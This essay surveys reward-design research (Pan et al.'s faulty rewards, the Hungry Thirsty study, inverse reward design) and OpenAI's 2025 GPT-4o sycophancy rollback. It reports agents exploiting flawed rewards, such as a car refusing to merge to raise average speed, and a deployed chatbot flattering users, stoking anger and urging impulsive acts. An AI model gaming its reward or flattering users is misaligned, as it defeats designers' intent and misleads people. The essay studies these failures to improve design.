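Designers also can't learn from a failure that doesn't happen during testing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined whether more capable agents are more likely to exploit a faulty reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on the faulty rewards, then scored the agents on the true rewards.

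With five of the nine rewards, the larger agents earned more of the faulty reward but less of the true one. In four of those five cases, agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy, and the true reward dropped sharply.

In one experiment, agents controlled cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys, but the faulty reward measured the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged, which slowed the other traffic a little. Large agents stopped and stayed on the slip road, which earned a higher reward. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 30 and the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

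A designer who had tested only small agents would have seen cars merging normally. Comparing the written reward with the true one might not have revealed the fault either. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the two were positively correlated even when the agent exploited the fault, though the merging task was an exception. More training can also expose a gap between the two rewards. In Riverraid, with a written reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward rose early in training and then fell.

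The researchers planted these faults themselves, and four of the nine did no harm as the agents grew, so the counts don't show how common the problem is in practice. But the results give designers a reason to retest even an unchanged reward whenever they train a more capable agent on it. Automatic alarms are not yet a good substitute for retesting. Pan and colleagues tried several that compared a new policy with one that people had already checked. Each alarm had, on at least one task, less than a 60% chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, when guessing would achieve 50%.

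### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To see how well this works, the researchers gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for a small task called Hungry Thirsty.

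The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls in between. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go to the water and drink. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

Participants chose one number for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows a reward that counts the steps on which the agent is fed, next to the rewards chosen by two participants, P25 and P23.

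| State | Count of fed steps | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | -1 | -0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | -0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. Each number makes sense by itself, but the agent adds them up. Suppose it is at the water, hungry but not thirsty, and the food is nine steps away. If it is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way, it can eat for about ten steps before it has to walk back. The whole trip takes 29 steps and earns

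$$\underbrace{9 \times 0.3}_{\text{walk to food}} + \underbrace{9 \times 1 - 0.35}_{\text{eat until thirsty}} - \underbrace{9 \times 1}_{\text{walk back}} + \underbrace{0.3}_{\text{drink}} = 2.65$$

If the agent stays at the water and drinks on every step to keep thirst away, it earns $29 \times 0.3 = 8.7$. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Lowering the 0.3 to zero would not fix this, because the trip would then earn -0.35 and staying at the water would earn 0. If the reward is instead the simple count of fed steps, the trip earns 10 and drinking earns 0.

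P23's fault is harder to spot. With food and water three steps apart, a lucky trip earns 11.35 in 17 steps, while drinking for the same 17 steps earns 8.5. With nine steps between them, the trip earns 14.05 in 29 steps and drinking earns 14.5, so the reward works only in the easier layout. P23 said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

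Of the 30 submitted rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 47% also worked when they were in opposite corners, so 53% did not encode the task. The main cause, as in P25's reward, was that most participants (83%) scored states by how good each one seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. People training virtual dogs in Ho and colleagues' experiments made much the same mistake when they praised every step along the path.

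These experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and about half of them, at least once, pointed out an error before changing a reward. But their agents' failures were hard to interpret, because food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained a new agent. A better result could come from a better reward or just an easier layout. A third of the possible layouts were the hard case, with food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained only the required minimum of three agents had about a 30% chance ($(2/3)^3$) of never seeing it.

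The learning algorithm's settings can also cause a failure. In a separate test, Booth and colleagues trained agents on a reward of 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and -1 for everything else. Over all of training, the agents were fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps when the discount was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. A designer who saw the second result might have rewritten the reward, even though changing the discount would have helped.

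Some participants discarded a reward that worked well. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that one of their discarded rewards did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. P20, for example, discarded a reward that produced about 138,000 fed steps with one algorithm and submitted one that produced about 1,000. The test didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so P20's final reward may have worked better with those.

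The participants could have avoided most of this trouble by submitting the count of fed steps as the reward, which all the available algorithms could learn from, but 97% of them added extra rewards. The study shows that trained people can watch several agents fail and still ask for the wrong thing, though it doesn't show how much watching helped, because it had no group that designed rewards without watching agents.

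### Seeing the failure or hearing what is missing

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, made a more direct comparison, using demonstrations instead of written rewards. A robot arm had to carry a mug across a table while keeping it upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. It had learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. Twelve people guided the arm through new demonstrations to correct it. Each person did this under three conditions: with no further information, after watching the arm carry out its faulty plan, and after the robot named the aim it was uncertain about.

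Watching the faulty run made no detectable difference. On a scale from 0 (the worst available behaviour) to 1 (the best), the new demonstrations lowered the score by 0.016 when people had watched the run and by 0.018 when they had no information (p = 0.966). When the robot named the aim, the score rose by 0.021. People who had watched the run often concentrated on the wrong aim, although the researchers had reminded them of all four.

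Much of the improvement depended on how the program used the demonstrations. It assumes that a person produces a run $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature of the run, such as the distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person values it, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attended to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, $\theta_i$ drops out of the formula and the program can't infer it. A person who ignored the laptop then looks the same as one who doesn't care about it. After the robot has asked about the laptop, the program can assume that the person is attending to it, and give $\beta_i$ a high value for the new demonstrations.

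Without this adjustment, demonstrations given after an explanation changed the result by -0.017, no better than the others. With the adjustment applied to everyone, the three conditions no longer differed significantly. So the question helped largely by giving the program information about what the person was attending to.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a small benefit from watching the robot, and each person saw only one faulty run per task. They were also correcting a mistake they hadn't made, because everyone started from the same set of demonstrations. People may find a gap in their own instructions harder to see, or they may find it easier because they know what they meant. Five participants liked the explanation best, five liked watching the robot best, and two preferred to work without either.

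### Treating the written reward as a clue

If designers often leave something out, a program can treat the reward they write as evidence of what they want instead of an exact statement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 and called it inverse reward design. Let $\tilde R$ be the written reward and $R$ the true one. After seeing $\tilde R$, the program updates its beliefs about $R$:

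$$P(R \mid \tilde R, \text{test room}) \propto P(\tilde R \mid R, \text{test room})\, P(R)$$

It assumes that a designer is likely to write $\tilde R$ if a robot trained on it does well by $R$ in the room where the designer tests it. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot tested her reward in a room without vases. Penalties of 0 and -1 for breaking a vase would have led to the same behaviour there, so the program assigns them equal probability. The robot then enters a room where the direct route to the exit goes through a vase. That route is worth 0.86 if vases don't matter and -0.09 if they do, or about 0.38 on average. The detour is worth 0.77 either way, so the robot takes it. It would do so even if the probability of a penalty were only 10%.

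The experts' results partly support the assumption behind this method. Most of their rewards worked in easy layouts, and many failed only in harder ones. But 17% failed even in the easy layouts, where a program that trusted them would draw the wrong conclusions. The cautious robot will also take needless detours if its owner doesn't mind broken vases.

Designers can also look for hard cases before the agent meets them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program search for environments in which the current reward would lead to poor behaviour. The designer sees these environments and can revise the reward. Robotics experts confirmed that the environments the program found led to undesirable behaviour. For Hungry Thirsty, such a search should find the layouts with food and water in opposite corners. The method needs a simulator or a model of the world, and a realistic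 collection of environments to search, and it may not find the worst cases.

*CRED* (2026) also chooses environments, but asks people to compare behaviours in them. In its user study, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 on a tabletop task, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. The researchers set the intended reward through the task instructions, so the result shows that people can convey a preference they have in mind, which is easier than remembering one they have forgotten.

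Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead check a written reward against a person's ranking of behaviours. Suppose a reward gives a safe car journey 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash -50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The reward and the person disagree on that pair but agree on the other five pairs among these four options. When there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

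$$\frac{5-1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

A score of 1 means complete agreement and -1 means complete disagreement. In one test, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They could always see an expert's ranking of 12 runs and video clips of those runs. With only this information, they chose the better reward 65% of the time, and about half of them did no better than guessing. When they also saw the score for each reward, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

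Here again, people who had examples of good and bad behaviour often couldn't tell which instructions would produce the good behaviour. The score helped them choose between rewards, but the study didn't ask them to write one. The "expert's" ranking also came from a formula based on the task's true aim. If a real expert forgets to rank a run with a broken vase, the score can't show that the reward lacks a penalty for breaking it.

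*ROOT* (2026) automates more of the work. The system monitors the robots it has trained, records what succeeded and failed, and uses those results to revise the reward. Survey respondents thought the resulting behaviour matched the requested task better than behaviour from other methods. They could judge this without understanding what was wrong with the earlier rewards.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

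Companies have to learn from faulty instructions too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. It described what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, at more length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

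OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of earlier conversations, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

A simple example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the total reward is

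$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

and that an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points less on the thumbs signal. With $w$ at 0.3, the honest answer is ahead by $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. With $w$ at 0.4, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what training favours, even though each signal is useful by itself.

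OpenAI first attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, and in its second account to several changes. Neither account describes a test that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

The company's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so this one missed flattery for much the same reason the new training signal did.

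Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of flattery for some time. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to test for flattery before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. People inside the company had some warning, but OpenAI changed its procedure only after a public failure.

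Later evidence suggests that some of the changes lasted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's answers for flattery and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. When OpenAI later made GPT-5 friendlier, it announced that internal tests had found no rise in flattery, according to a quotation in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on its developer forum. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* then introduced tests for emotional reliance on the model, which OpenAI had studied before the GPT-4o update but not included in its release process.

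These are the company's own measurements, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new training signal may not explain the whole improvement. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also raises the concern that training against obvious flattery could teach a model subtler kinds that people don't notice. A test based on the same signs as the training signal would miss those too.

Outside researchers have found partial progress. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 in ChatGPT flattered users less than GPT-4o and disagreed with them more, but still averaged nearly one instance of flattery or similar behaviour per reply. Results for the version that developers use reversed between tests two months apart, so a single test is a poor guide to how a model will behave later. The research organisation Transluce found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to encourage delusions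 or dependence, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*.

The original incentive for flattery remains, though. Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-5, for a study in *Science*. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, yet they preferred the flattering models. A company that rewards its models for users' approval will therefore keep getting feedback that favours flattery.
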